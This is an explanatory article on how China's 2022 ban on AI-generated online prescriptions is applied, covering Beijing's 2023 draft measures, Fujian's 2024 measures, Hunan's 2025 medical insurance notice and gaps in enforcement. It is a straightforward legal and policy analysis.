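# How Beijing and Hunan apply China's ban on AI-generated prescriptions

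## The national rule of 2022 and what it leaves to the provinces

China forbids hospitals that treat patients online from using artificial intelligence (AI) to generate prescriptions automatically. The ban is one sentence in the Detailed Rules for the Supervision of Internet Diagnosis and Treatment (Trial). The National Health Commission (NHC), the ministry that regulates doctors and hospitals, issued the rules jointly with the National Administration of Traditional Chinese Medicine on 8 February 2022. Provincial and city authorities are mostly responsible for applying the ban.

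The Rules govern internet hospitals, which are licensed medical institutions, or their online arms, that treat patients over the internet. The company WeDoctor opened the first one in 2015 in Wuzhen, Zhejiang province. By June 2021 there were more than 1,600, according to the National Health Commission's *New rules in pipeline to overhaul e-healthcare* (2021), and 215 million people were using online healthcare of some kind at the end of 2020. Internet hospitals may provide only some of the care that a clinic does. Chinese rules call this care internet diagnosis and treatment, and it consists mainly of follow-up visits for common and chronic diseases.

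### How a patient gets a prescription drug online

A patient who needs more blood pressure medicine, for example, opens a hospital's app, proves their identity and uploads records showing that a physical hospital has already diagnosed the condition. A doctor reads the records, decides whether this is a follow-up visit, then writes a prescription and signs it electronically. A pharmacist then checks the prescription, a step called prescription review. Under the 2018 trial measures on internet hospitals, *互联网医院管理办法（试行）*, the prescription takes effect only once a pharmacist has passed it. The hospital or a pharmacy business then supplies the medicine and may hire another firm to deliver it. Doctors may not prescribe narcotic or psychotropic drugs this way, and for a child under six they must confirm that a guardian is present.

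Three authorities each supervise part of this chain. The NHC and the local health commissions oversee the doctor, the hospital, the consultation and the prescription.

Drug regulators, led by the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), oversee the sale of drugs. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *药品网络销售监督管理办法* (2022), the measures on online drug sales in force since 1 December 2022, make provincial regulators responsible for trading platforms, wholesalers and companies that hold drug approvals, and city and county regulators responsible for retail pharmacies that sell online. According to PwC's *中国发布互联网药房法规* (2022), a pharmacy must make sure that each prescription comes from a genuine source, sign an agreement with its electronic prescription provider, and mark used prescriptions to prevent reuse. It must also have its own qualified staff review prescriptions, so the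 pharmacist's check can fall under health rules in a hospital and under drug rules in a shop.

The Healthcare Security Administration, which runs public medical insurance, becomes involved when the insurance fund pays, and its power over a hospital or pharmacy comes from a contract. Under an undated draft of the Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's *关于进一步深化新一代信息技术应用加快互联网医院高质量发展的若干措施*, for example, internet hospitals would sign agreements with the city's insurance agency, and the fund would cover online care for common, chronic and certain other outpatient conditions. Hunan's notice of February 2025 came from this insurance branch of government, not the health commission.

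### From the 2018 measures to the 2022 Rules

For years, Chinese drug regulation barred manufacturers and traders from selling prescription drugs directly to the public online. The law firm Han Kun (2022) describes how this changed. A revised Drug Administration Law took effect on 1 December 2019 and allowed online sales of all but specially controlled drugs, subject to detailed rules still to be issued. In April 2021 the State Council's General Office required electronic prescriptions to be genuine and reliable, so online sales of prescription drugs came to depend on these prescriptions and how platforms obtained them.

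Health regulators already had rules for online prescriptions. In 2018 the NHC and its traditional medicine counterpart issued the internet hospital measures and a companion text on online care, *互联网诊疗管理办法（试行）*. The companion text barred first visits online. It allowed doctors to prescribe only after studying the patient's records, and it required the doctor's electronic signature and a pharmacist's review on every online prescription. Neither text mentioned AI. An electronic signature shows that someone used a doctor's credentials, but it is weak evidence of who wrote the prescription.

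On some platforms, customers chose a drug first and then received a matching prescription, which software sometimes generated automatically. News reports had exposed such practices several times, according to Huanqiu's *保证线上诊疗质量,互联网诊疗监管细则来了*.

The NHC published a draft of the new Rules on 26 October 2021. It required doctors to receive patients themselves, so that nobody else could do it in their name, and still allowed online follow-up visits. Lin (2021), in *China Mulls Banning Online Diagnosis as It Moves to Rein In E-Healthcare*, misread the draft as requiring doctors to see all patients in person and reported that online consultations might soon end.

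The final text goes slightly further on AI than the draft. Gu, Li and You (2022) compared the two versions for Han Kun in *解读《互联网诊疗监管细则（试行）》*. Article 13 of the draft required the doctor personally to "receive" the patient, while the final article requires the doctor personally to "provide diagnosis and treatment services". The three lawyers take the new phrase to cover every stage of an online visit, including diagnosis and prescribing, so that software cannot replace the doctor at any of them. The ban on AI-generated prescriptions was probably already in the draft. Zhang Xiaoxu, an analyst at the healthcare website VCBeat, listed it among the draft's prohibitions in November 2021, and Gu and colleagues report no change to it.

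The draft would have made hospitals store chats, audio and video from each consultation for at least 15 years. The final Rules cut this to three years and keep the 15-year requirement only for the medical record.

The NHC posted the final text on its website on 15 March 2022, five weeks after the date on the document, under the title *关于印发互联网诊疗监管细则（试行）的通知* (2022).

### What the Rules require of doctors and software

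The Rules have 41 articles, three of which govern prescription writing (National Health Commission, 2022).

Article 13 requires doctors to pass a real-name check before seeing a patient and to provide the care personally. Neither other people nor "artificial intelligence software" may pose as the doctor or provide care in the doctor's place.

Article 18 sets out how to apply the 2018 ban on first visits. The patient must supply records that contain a definite diagnosis, such as outpatient notes or a discharge summary. The doctor keeps them and judges whether the visit counts as a follow-up. If it is a first visit, or if the patient's condition has changed, the doctor must stop at once and send the patient to a physical hospital. Provincial officials had wanted such a definition. Yu Xinle, deputy head of Zhejiang's health commission, told Yao of the newspaper *Health News* that provinces had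 not dared to define a follow-up visit before the national text did. Article 18 matters for AI because it requires the doctor to judge whether the visit is a follow-up before any prescription is written.

Article 21 requires the treating doctor to write the prescription in person and strictly forbids using "artificial intelligence and the like" to generate prescriptions automatically. Pharmacies and hospitals may supply prescription drugs only on a doctor's prescription. Nobody may give the patient medicine before the prescription exists, which rules out the practice of selling a drug first and producing the prescription later.

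Gu and colleagues think very little of this was new, since the general rules on prescriptions already allowed only doctors to prescribe. Shu Ting, one of the main drafters, likewise told Yao that the standard for online care had never risen and had always matched the standard offline. Yet many in the industry expected Article 21 to disrupt platforms that made their money mainly by selling drugs. Both views can be right, because a rule that adds no new requirements can still hurt companies that had been ignoring the old ones.

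### Three test cases

A patient might pick a medicine in an app, answer a few questions and receive a prescription that no doctor has looked at. Article 21 of the Rules forbids this outright, and so does Article 13, because the software has replaced the doctor. The National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国医师法* (2021), the Physicians Law, defines a doctor as a medical professional who has qualified and registered with a medical institution, so the software cannot count as the treating doctor. Adding a real doctor's name and signature to the output would also breach the separate ban on impersonation. A pharmacist's later approval does not make the prescription lawful, since the pharmacist's task is to check a doctor's prescription and no doctor wrote one.

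The Rules apply to medical institutions. Under Article 34, an internet hospital with its own licence bears legal responsibility, but if it is only a second name for a physical hospital, the physical hospital is responsible. Partner companies' responsibility depends on the law and their cooperation agreements. The health commission may therefore have limited authority over the firm that wrote the software.

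The Rules do not resolve the hard case, in which software reads the patient's records and fills in the drug, dose and duration, and a doctor approves the result with one click.

The ban arguably covers a prescription that software generates and a doctor approves with a click. Article 21 forbids automatic generation, and the software has generated the prescription whatever the doctor does next. The article also requires the doctor to write the prescription in person, and a click is hardly writing. The ban's purpose supports this reading too, because a platform could otherwise keep its automated sales by hiring a doctor to click through the approvals.

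The opposing argument relies on the Chinese verb for the doctor's act, *kaiju* (开具), which can mean to issue a document as well as to write it out. On that reading, the doctor issues the prescription by signing it, and the software's earlier output is only a draft with no legal effect. Some outside readers lean this way. The China Project's *Beijing issues draft rules for AI prescriptions and telemedicine* describes Beijing's 2023 draft as banning the generation of prescriptions "without human supervision", a qualification absent from the national text. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025), a legal guide, interprets the national Rules as stopping AI from replacing licensed professionals in delivering care or issuing prescriptions, which leaves room for software that drafts prescriptions for a doctor to issue.

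The most useful distinction comes from Gu and colleagues, who write that an assisting system in an ordinary clinic may serve only as a reference for the doctor and may not prescribe in the doctor's place, and that the same should hold online. By that test, a doctor who studies the records, considers a suggested drug and changes the dose has used the system as a reference, while one who approves a completed form in two seconds probably has not. But the Rules do not define automatic generation or set a minimum for what a doctor must do before signing. Much ordinary practice falls between these two cases, particularly because so many online visits are requests to renew a medicine the patient already takes. A form filled in from the last visit is convenient and often correct. The words "and the like" might even extend the ban to a simple template with no AI.

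The third case is software that checks a prescription only after a doctor has written it, and warns if two of the drugs interact badly. Neither Article 13 nor Article 21 forbids this, because the doctor has written the prescription and the software has replaced nobody. Other law may still apply. According to Chambers, regulators typically place AI that directly influences treatment decisions in Class III, the most strictly regulated class of medical device.

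A warning program would raise a different problem if a hospital let it approve prescriptions in the pharmacist's place. The AI clauses of the 2022 Rules protect the doctor's role but do not mention the pharmacist's, although the National Health Commission page on the draft had listed the use of AI to "give or approve prescriptions" among the industry's disorders. Under the 2018 measures, however, a prescription is valid only if a pharmacist approves it, and at least one pharmacist must be on duty whenever the internet hospital is open. A hospital short of pharmacists may use those of a qualified outside firm, but the measures do not provide for using software instead.

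### Supervision, penalties and the provincial measures

An inspector would have to rely on the records to tell whether a doctor considered a prescription carefully or just clicked to approve it. Article 4 tells each provincial health authority to build a supervision platform, a data system for monitoring online care, and Article 25 requires hospitals to keep every consultation traceable and to open a data interface to the platform. The authority collects only the data it needs, including medical records, electronic prescriptions, drug use and complaints. It reports problems to the hospital and sets a deadline for correcting them. Article 25 also encourages provinces to use AI to analyse this data, so they may use it to look for improper prescriptions despite the ban on AI-generated ones.

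Gu and colleagues expect the records to help regulators detect AI-generated prescriptions. That seems right for the first test case, where a prescription would have no real consultation behind it, but less certain for the second. Article 25's list does not expressly include the software's draft, the doctor's changes to it or the time between opening and signing. A province that wanted to check how doctors sign off on software drafts would have to ask for that data.

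The Rules contain no penalties of their own. Article 35 refers breaches to other laws and regulations, including the Physicians Law and the Regulations on the Administration of Medical Institutions, which determine the available sanctions. Zhou argues in *中国におけるインターネット医療の法規制* that China's regulation of online medicine has a general weakness, in that it relies mainly on low-ranking rules and its supervisors have unclear duties and too little capacity. The 2022 Rules are themselves low-ranking, as a trial document issued by the general offices of two national bodies.

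Article 39 requires every province to write implementing measures suited to local conditions. Yao explains that some provinces had years of experience with online care and good data systems, while others had barely started. Existing supervision platforms also differed in what they monitored and in how much detail. Article 39 sets no deadline and no minimum content. Because Article 5 connects each hospital to the platform of the province where it is located, a province's measures apply to the hospitals located there, wherever their patients live. A resident of a strict province can therefore receive a prescription from an internet hospital in a lenient one.

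Provinces have moved at different speeds. The Fujian Health Commission's *福建省互联网诊疗监管实施办法（试行）* (2024) appeared on 8 February 2024, exactly two years after the national Rules. The Guangxi Health Commission's draft, *广西壮族自治区互联网诊疗监管细则实施办法（试行）（征求意见稿）*, would give hospitals 24 hours to upload treatment data, a limit absent from the national Rules. Beijing's health commission released a draft for comment in August 2023. *Beijing to Toughen Rules on Online Diagnosis and Treatment, Ban AI-Generated Prescriptions* (Zhang, 2023) reports that it too would require doctors to write prescriptions themselves and pharmacists to check them before patients receive them.

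## Beijing's draft measures of August 2023

Beijing has the rank of a province, so Article 39 of the national Rules obliges its health commission to write implementing measures. The Beijing Municipal Health Commission released a draft in August 2023. According to *Beijing Drafts Regulations for Internet Diagnosis and Treatment, Prohibits AI Prescriptions*, on the trade site FLCube, the draft was titled the Implementation Measures for Internet Diagnosis and Treatment Supervision in Beijing (Trial) and was open for public comment from 17 August to 16 September. The national and foreign press began covering the draft on 21 August, when Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the city's Communist Party committee, reported it.

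The draft covered every medical institution in the city that treats patients online, not only internet hospitals. In Dongcheng, a central district, 24 institutions offered online care in 2023, 15 of them privately run, according to an official reply to a local legislator, *关于东城区第十七届人大第三次会议第31号建议的答复意见（A类）*. Only five had an internet hospital. The numbers differ because the National Health Commission's 2018 measures let a hospital that uses only its own doctors online choose whether to register an internet hospital. Four of the five were second names of physical hospitals. The fifth, run under the traditional medicine brand Tongrentang, had its own licence.

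### What Beijing copied and what it added

Beijing's draft repeated the national ban on AI-generated prescriptions, which had applied in the city since February 2022. It also repeated the clause that forbids AI software to impersonate or replace a doctor. Liang (2023), in *Beijing to ban AI-generated online medical prescriptions*, reported that the draft had 41 articles, the same number as the national Rules.

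| Subject | National Rules of 2022 | Beijing draft of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI acting in the doctor's place | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Automatic generation of prescriptions by AI | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Medicine supplied before a prescription exists | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Doctor's clinical experience | No minimum | At least three years of independent work |
| Consent of the institution where the doctor is registered | Left to local rules on working at several hospitals | Required |
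| Pharmacist's approval | Left to other regulations | Required before the prescription takes effect |
| Identity checks | Doctors and patients | Doctors and patients |
| Record keeping | 15 years for medical records, three for chats, audio and video | Same periods |
| Prices | Published on the platform | Published on the platform |
| Supervision | Each province builds a platform | The city commission builds a platform |
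| Services other than treatment | No list of exclusions | Booking, report queries and similar services excluded |

Most of the differences are smaller than they look. The pharmacist's approval comes from the 2018 measures on internet hospitals. The three-year minimum probably does too, since FLCube describes the draft as aligned with both 2018 texts. The draft would have helped hospitals by listing the doctor's and the pharmacist's duties together instead of leaving them spread across several documents, but this is hardly a new policy on AI.

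The duty to build a supervision platform also predated the draft, although Zhang's report that the commission "will set up" one reads as if the project were new. The 2018 measures required provinces to build a platform before licensing any internet hospital, and Dongcheng licensed Tongrentang's in January 2022. Either Beijing already had a platform by then or it had licensed an internet hospital without one.

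The list of excluded services seems to be Beijing's own. The draft left out medical navigation (helping patients find the right department), appointment booking, queries about test reports, public-interest livestreams and the supply of medical literature, all of which would follow other national rules. A chatbot that sends a patient with a rash to the dermatology department would therefore have fallen outside the draft. If the same chatbot also named a disease and chose a cream, it would have moved into diagnosis and treatment, where both of the draft's AI clauses applied. This boundary would be harder to police in an app that offers both services in one conversation.

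The draft apparently did not settle whether a doctor may approve a prescription that software has filled in. FLCube's account of it includes no definition of automatic generation and no minimum steps the doctor must take before signing.

### Reading the draft in the year of ChatGPT

By August 2023, many journalists were treating any Chinese rule on AI as a response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022. Cao's *Beijing to limit use of generative AI in online healthcare activities* placed the draft amid "growing interest in ChatGPT-like services" and said that, if passed, it would make Beijing the first local government to explicitly limit generative AI in healthcare. Cao mentioned the national restrictions of 2022, but the framing is still slightly misleading, because the national ban predates ChatGPT by nearly ten months and covers AI in general. The ban was more likely aimed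 at platforms that sold the drug first and produced the prescription afterwards.

The China Project suggested that Beijing's rules might set a precedent for the National Health Commission, but the national Rules came first. It also linked the draft to the campaign against corruption in Chinese healthcare, which was then well under way. This link was more plausible, because the draft prohibited hospitals from compiling prescription statistics for commercial purposes, and drug companies can use such figures to work out what rebate to pay a doctor. But this prohibition also came from the national Rules, in Article 21.

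Chinese outlets gave differing amounts of background. Global Times' *Beijing to further regulate online medical services, prohibit AI generated prescriptions* (2023) said that the 2022 Rules already barred AI software from replacing doctors, but left out the national ban on AI prescriptions. It mentioned the temporary rules on generative AI that the internet regulator and other authorities had issued in July 2023, without claiming that they had led to the draft. It cited platforms that lacked pricing standards or qualifications for online care as a reason for more regulation. Liang and Zhang did not mention the national Rules, so their readers could reasonably have thought that the city of Beijing had introduced the ban.

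Some coverage treated the draft measures as final. Asia Insurance Review reported that the city's health authorities "have prohibited" AI-generated prescriptions. Asia Growth Partners, a consultancy, made the same mistake in the headline of its commentary, *Beijing Prohibits Use of AI-Generated Prescriptions*.

That commentary is nonetheless one of the few pieces to discuss whether AI was good enough to prescribe. It cited a research report by the brokerage Huatai Securities, which found that ChatGPT had not yet reached its best accuracy on medical questions in Chinese, that some of its answers were misleading, and that its advice was limited because it could not process medical images. These are weaker reasons to keep a doctor in charge now that chatbots accept images and give much better medical answers than in 2023. The ban would apply equally to software that never made a mistake, so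 it does not depend on these weaknesses. Its firmer basis is that a prescription needs a qualified person who has judged the case and can be held responsible for it.

Commentators also made the case for medical AI, mainly by listing products. Asia Growth Partners pointed to Google's Med-PaLM 2, a model that answers medical questions, and to DAX Express, a program from Microsoft's subsidiary Nuance that drafts clinical notes. In China, the hospital software company Weining Health had begun training a medical model called WiNGPT in January 2023. None of this directly conflicts with the ban, because a company can sell software that answers questions or writes up notes without letting it issue prescriptions.

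Doctors and companies are largely missing from the debate over the draft, and the reports by Liang, Zhang, Global Times and The China Project quote none of them. The nearest evidence is from the year before, when Yao collected reactions to the national Rules. Du Yuantai, deputy head of Beijing Hospital, thought that the Rules simply moved the requirements for physical hospitals online. Li Tiantian, founder of the doctors' website DXY, said that every country regulates medicine heavily and that online care could not compromise on quality or safety either. Both were speaking to a health-sector newspaper about rules already in force, a setting unlikely to bring out strong objections. They may well have felt the same about the Beijing draft, which repeated those rules, but neither was asked about it.

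In *北京市医疗机构互联网诊疗现况调研及分析*, Tan, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), researchers at a Beijing centre for health data and policy, surveyed the city's institutions qualified to offer online care. They found that such care had developed rapidly. They too called for stronger supervision, along with better conditions for growth and more public acceptance.

### No final text

No final version of the Beijing measures has been found, and nothing confirms that the city adopted them. They are therefore best cited as a 2023 draft, not as a rule in force. The annual disclosure report of Beijing's health commission (北京市卫生健康委员会) records that the commission put six draft regulatory documents out for public comment in 2023, but that passage names only one, on hospital reviews, so it leaves the question of adoption open. Consultation is also weak evidence of adoption, since an authority may shelve a draft, merge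 it into another document or issue it years later under a different title.

The uncertainty has little practical effect on the ban on AI-generated prescriptions. The national Rules took effect on the day the National Health Commission issued them and bind Beijing's hospitals directly. A Beijing hospital that lets software produce prescriptions therefore breaks Article 21 whether or not the local measures exist. Beijing may lack local detail, such as the list of excluded services, and its own text for inspectors and hospitals to work from.

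### Fujian's measures

Fujian, a province on the south-east coast, did issue its 52-article measures on 8 February 2024. The Fujian Health Commission kept the national ban on AI-generated prescriptions word for word and focused on checking whether hospitals obey it.

Article 14 of Fujian's measures bars software from taking the doctor's place in services including diagnosis, prescribing and *suifang* (随访), the practice of checking on patients after treatment. This makes explicit the broad reading that Gu and colleagues gave the national clause in 2022. The article also requires health authorities to use platform data to check whether doctors logged in, were online and saw the patient, and to follow up in person on anything suspicious.

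Article 20 applies similar checks to each prescription. The province's platform compares it with the record of the visit to check whether a consultation took place, whether the treating doctor wrote the prescription and whether the patient needed the medicine. It screens for prescriptions a doctor writes for a drug the patient or a relative has already chosen, prescriptions created afterwards to match a purchase record, and overprescribing. The first two closely resemble the sales practices behind the national ban, and an inspector can look for them without having to prove that AI was involved.

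To support these checks, the platform may, where necessary, record login times, internet addresses and the devices that doctors and patients used. Hospitals must also upload their treatment data in real time. This is much more than the national Rules list. The data should reveal an account that is active in two cities at once, or a doctor who signs prescriptions without any visits. It is less likely to reveal a doctor who logs in normally, exchanges a few messages with the patient and then accepts whatever the software filled in. Fujian does not expressly ask hospitals to keep the software's original suggestion, and without it an inspector cannot see what the doctor changed.

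Fujian treats software that checks prescriptions differently from software that writes them. Article 22 allows a hospital to use an "intelligent" review system to help its pharmacists if it employs a reasonable number of pharmacists to re-examine the results. The measures set no fixed ratio of pharmacists to prescriptions, but a hospital with two pharmacists and thousands of online prescriptions a day would have a hard time defending that number as reasonable. Article 39 encourages health authorities to use AI to judge whether online care is lawful.

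The measures were valid for two years, so they lapsed on 8 February 2026 unless the province has renewed them. The national ban still applies there either way.

### Beijing's later drafts on pharmacists and medical AI

In December 2025, Beijing addressed online prescriptions again in a draft city standard on the quality of internet pharmacy services, *互联网药学服务质量管理规范*. The Beijing Municipal Health Commission proposed the standard, and five institutions, including Peking Union Medical College Hospital, wrote it. Its code, DB11/T, marks it as a recommended standard, so it would carry less weight than a regulation even in its final form.

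The draft standard concerns prescription review and does not name AI. A pharmacist receives the prescription and checks that it is lawful, complete and suitable for the patient, for instance that the dose is correct and no two drugs interact dangerously. If it passes, the pharmacist signs it electronically. Otherwise, the pharmacist contacts the doctor, who must change it or explain the choice and send it back for another check. The hospital may not charge for the prescription or dispense it until the pharmacist approves it. The reviewing pharmacist needs at least three years' experience of dispensing in a clinic or ward and training in review.

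The draft tells hospitals to give pharmacists an information system to assist them, to use medication-safety programs to block prescriptions that risk serious harm, and to assess the quality of these programs. Software could therefore block a dangerous prescription on its own, but only a pharmacist could approve a prescription. This partly protects the pharmacist's role, which the AI clauses of the 2022 Rules do not cover. The protection does not extend to how prescriptions are written, because a pharmacist who receives a sensible one has no particular reason to ask whether the doctor or a program chose the drug.

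Meanwhile the city has been promoting medical AI. The consultation draft of its 2025–2027 action plan, *北京市加快推动“人工智能+医药健康”创新发展行动计划（2025-2027年）*, sets a target of at least ten uses of AI across medical services, elderly care, medical education, insurance and public health by 2027. It supports AI assistants for specialists and general practitioners, and tools to help with treatment plans, medical records and medication decisions. For patients, it supports AI in triage, advice on medicines, managing chronic diseases and aftercare, where Fujian forbids software to replace the doctor.

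The draft plan does not propose that AI write prescriptions, and it mostly describes software assisting and cooperating with doctors. But it promotes "decision support" for medication, which covers a wide range of tools, without saying where support ends. A program that warns of a patient's weak kidneys is safely within the national Rules, but the Rules leave unclear whether a program may fill in the prescription form for the doctor to approve. Hospitals that buy these tools will have to judge for themselves.

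Beijing has also begun to test a wider role for online care. Asia News Network's *Beijing launches pilot for online paediatric consultations to ease hospital crowding* (2026) reported in February that the National Health Commission had approved a one-year pilot in the city that lets doctors see children with certain conditions online for a first visit. According to China Daily, a guardian must be present, and the doctor must end the session and refer the child to a hospital if the case is unsuitable. The reports mention no exception to the ban on AI-generated prescriptions. The doctor's own judgement arguably matters more on a first visit than on a renewal, because there may be no earlier diagnosis or prescription to check a program's suggestion against.

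## Hunan's medical insurance notice of February 2025 and the reaction to it

The ban returned to the news in February 2025, when the press reported on a notice from the Hunan Healthcare Security Administration, the central Chinese province's public medical insurer. The notice is mainly about pharmacies and is titled *关于进一步加强基本医疗保障定点零售药店管理的通知* (Notice on Further Strengthening the Management of Designated Retail Pharmacies under Basic Medical Insurance). A designated pharmacy has a contract with the insurance fund, which pays towards the medicines insured customers buy there.

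The Hunan notice was final, whereas Beijing's 2023 text was a draft for comment. In June 2026 the provincial news site Huasheng Online still listed the notice among Hunan's rules on prescriptions.

The notice's exact date of issue is uncertain. Radio Free Asia's *Officials in China's Hunan ban online doctors from using AI prescriptions* (2025) dates the statement to 25 February, the day China Daily ran its story. That is probably too late, because other papers carried the notice on the 24th, and the Radio Free Asia article quotes an expert who was discussing doctors' use of AI with a Chengdu newspaper on 23 February. The news reports give no document number, so the notice is best cited by its title and issuer, with February 2025 as the month it became widely known.

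Several reports were also unclear about who had issued the notice. The China Daily story, *Hunan bars use of AI to prescribe medicines* (Zou, 2025), opens with "health authorities" and names the insurance administration only in the next paragraph. The provincial government reposted that text on its English website as *Hunan Bars Use of AI to Prescribe Medicines* (2025). Radio Free Asia never names the insurance administration. This matters because an insurance administration and a health commission have different powers.

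### What the notice requires

The notice deals with AI in one sentence, within a passage on the prescriptions that customers use at designated pharmacies. 福建卫生报 (2025), a Fujian health newspaper, described the passage in a report taken from the news outlet Red Star News. The passage requires internet hospitals to connect to the province's electronic prescription centre, the insurance system's platform for passing prescriptions from doctors to pharmacies, and to send their prescriptions through it. They must also follow the national measures of 2018 and the Rules of 2022, and doctors must communicate "effectively and adequately" with the patient or the patient's family. The passage then bans AI from automatically generating prescriptions, in the same words as Article 21 of the 2022 Rules.

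Zou also reports that every electronic prescription must come from a doctor certified under the province's medical insurance system, and that two pharmacists must check it, one at the medical institution and one at the shop.

A notice on pharmacies deals with internet hospitals because customers who arrive without a prescription may obtain one on the spot. The neighbouring province of Jiangxi expressly allows this in rules adopted in 2026. According to *向“虚假问诊”“AI代开方”亮剑 江西开出治理处方药零售乱象第一方* (舒, 2026), a pharmacy there may direct such customers to an internet hospital it has a contract with, provided that a doctor really sees the patient and nobody hands over the medicine first. The pharmacy wants the sale and the internet hospital wants the pharmacy's business, so neither gains much when a doctor refuses to prescribe.

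A prescription that software produces in seconds is a more serious problem if it could be used to draw on public insurance money as well as to sell medicine. In 2023 the national insurer told provinces to bring more pharmacies into the scheme that pays for outpatient care. Shanghai's *关于做好定点零售药店纳入门诊统筹管理的通知* (2023) applies that instruction. It lets the fund pay for listed medicines at a participating pharmacy if the customer has a prescription from one of the city's designated medical institutions.

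The electronic prescription centre was already part of national policy. For "dual-channel" drugs, which the fund covers both in hospitals and at selected pharmacies, the national insurer wanted all pharmacy prescriptions to pass through such centres from 1 January 2025. Hunan had also had a plan for transferring and supervising prescriptions since 2021, but Huasheng Online names the health commission, the traditional medicine administration and the drug regulator as its issuers, not the insurer. The 2025 notice therefore added little to the law on AI, but it brought in a second authority with its own reasons to enforce the ban.

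### One insured purchase, step by step

Suppose a retired teacher in Changsha, the provincial capital, has taken the same blood pressure tablet for years and wants the medical insurance fund to pay its share of the next box. The Hunan notice covers the middle steps of this purchase. National rules and documents from other places help fill in the steps before and after, although local details may differ.

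The teacher requests a follow-up visit through an internet hospital's app. Hunan's first check is that the insurance system has certified the doctor. As an example of what such a status can mean, a draft from Heilongjiang province, which applies a 2024 national guideline, defines a "payment qualification" that medical staff hold through the insurer's service agreement, separate from any official licensing. An insurer could presumably withdraw this qualification so that the fund no longer paid for a doctor's work, even though the doctor could still practise.

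The notice then requires an adequate consultation, in which the doctor might ask about recent readings, side effects and other medicines. This is probably Hunan's most practical requirement for catching automated prescriptions. An inspector may struggle to prove that software chose a drug, but can easily see from the stored chat that a consultation consisted of one automatic greeting and a ticked box.

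The doctor then writes the prescription and may not have AI write it. A pharmacist at the medical institution reviews it, and it goes to the pharmacy through the electronic prescription centre.

At the pharmacy, a second pharmacist checks that the prescription is genuine, suitable for the patient and within the rules. Under Shanghai's *关于进一步规范本市医保药品外配处方管理的通知* (2024), a notice on prescriptions filled at outside pharmacies, the pharmacy confirms the medicine, the prescription's expiry date and the patient's details. It may refuse to dispense, and it must report a doubtful prescription to the district insurance office. The hospital must regularly analyse its outside prescriptions, warn staff who prescribe improperly and report patients who use a false name or resell subsidised medicine.

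Payment is the last step at the pharmacy. Shenzhen's *医疗保障定点零售药店服务管理标准化指南* (2025), a guide for designated pharmacies, puts an identity check at the till, just before the insurance settlement. The teacher pays their own share and the pharmacy claims the rest from the insurer, which can still examine the claim afterwards.

This chain should work well against forged prescriptions and those written by people with no standing in the insurance system. Like Fujian's checks, it is weaker against a real doctor who accepts whatever the software has filled in. Both pharmacists would see a sensible dose of a familiar drug under a certified doctor's name. The centre would record where the prescription came from and went, but not who chose the drug.

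### What the insurer can do, and where its power stops

The insurer's main power is its contract with each hospital and pharmacy. Henan, a different province to the north, defines the pharmacy contract in its 2025 interim measures on designated pharmacies (*河南省零售药店医疗保障定点管理暂行办法*) as an "administrative agreement", which the insurance agency and the pharmacy negotiate but which carries rights and duties under administrative law. The agency signs it to carry out a public task, so the agency is more than a commercial customer.

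Under *医疗保障基金使用监督管理条例实施细则* (2026), national rules in force since 1 April 2026, the agency signs agreements with suitable hospitals and pharmacies, reviews and pays their bills, and checks that they keep to the terms. If they break the terms, it can refuse payment, suspend the agreement or end it. The healthcare security administration above the agency has a separate power to investigate breaches of insurance law.

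An insurance agency can enforce its contracts strictly, as Shenzhen's did in May 2025. The city's insurance fund centre, 深圳市医疗保险基金管理中心 (2025), published a list of 55 institutions that had broken their agreements. It called 22 of them in for talks and ended the contracts of the other 33, of which 29 were pharmacies. The breaches included billing the fund when no insurance-approved doctor was on duty and using unqualified staff. None of them concerned AI. Under one ground for ending contracts, if a shop loses its contract because of misconduct by a chain's owner or manager, the other shops under the same person lose theirs at the same time.

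Hunan's insurers already policed pharmacists' work before the notice. A 2023 list of violations from Yongzhou, in southern Hunan, includes opening without a pharmacist on duty, failing to review prescriptions and altering them without authority. A pharmacy that let software approve prescriptions could breach such terms even if its contract never mentioned AI. Zou and Radio Free Asia report no special penalty for breaking the notice's rule on AI, so the ordinary contract remedies presumably apply.

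The largest gap is purchases that patients pay for themselves. If the retired teacher orders the tablets in a shopping app and doesn't claim the money back, the insurer has no bill to refuse. Online retail sales of medicines in China passed 70 billion yuan in 2024 and 80 billion in 2025, according to the news site 环球网. Those figures don't separate insured from private purchases, but a rule that depended only on insurance contracts would miss some of these sales. The national ban still applies to the internet hospital, and the drug regulator still oversees the seller. The regulator's May 2026 guide on online prescription sales, which 环球网 also describes, requires a genuine prescription and forbids replacing the pharmacist's review with AI, with no exception for customers who pay with their own money.

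Even for insured purchases, the insurer cannot punish everyone involved. It has no contract with a firm that only supplies prescribing software, and it does not license the doctor. Jiangxi's 2026 notice divides responsibility more clearly. As 舒 reports, market regulators there punish pharmacies that sell without a prescription, the health commission punishes doctors who prescribe without a consultation, and the insurer works with the market regulators against insurance fund fraud. All three share data and act together against prescriptions written by AI. Hunan's insurer would likewise need the health commission if it wanted to have a doctor disciplined as well as withhold payment.

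### Hospitals were adopting DeepSeek at the same time

The notice probably got much of its publicity because of its timing. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had become famous a few weeks earlier, and hospitals were hurrying to install its models, which they could download and run on their own computers. Zou names three such hospitals in Hunan: the People's Hospital of Hunan Province, Hunan Chest Hospital and Chenzhou First People's Hospital.

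The first of these connected DeepSeek to its office system on 16 February. Lu Xi, deputy director of its information centre, told China Daily that the model had handled 4.27 million requests by that Friday, with an average of 1,237 staff using it each day. If the count began on the 16th, each user made nearly 600 requests a day on average, so the total probably includes automatic calls from other software and is poor evidence of how often doctors consulted the model. Lu also said that frequent uses included interpreting test results and guidance on medication, which is more informative than the total.

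At Hunan Chest Hospital, surgeons used an AI assistant to help plan chest operations. Shi Zili, who heads the surgery department, compared DeepSeek to a mentor who corrects homework. 福建卫生报 reported that the Second Affiliated Hospital of Fujian Medical University used the model in a similar way, to comment on the strengths and weaknesses of a doctor's treatment plan and point out possible errors in the records. In both cases the software reviewed a doctor's plan, which is very different from writing a prescription for an online customer.

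The notice forbids none of these uses. Its sentence on AI concerns the automatic generation of prescriptions at internet hospitals and does not restrict image reading, record keeping, triage or advice to doctors. Guidance on medication is the use closest to generating a prescription, and the notice separates the two no more clearly than the national Rules do.

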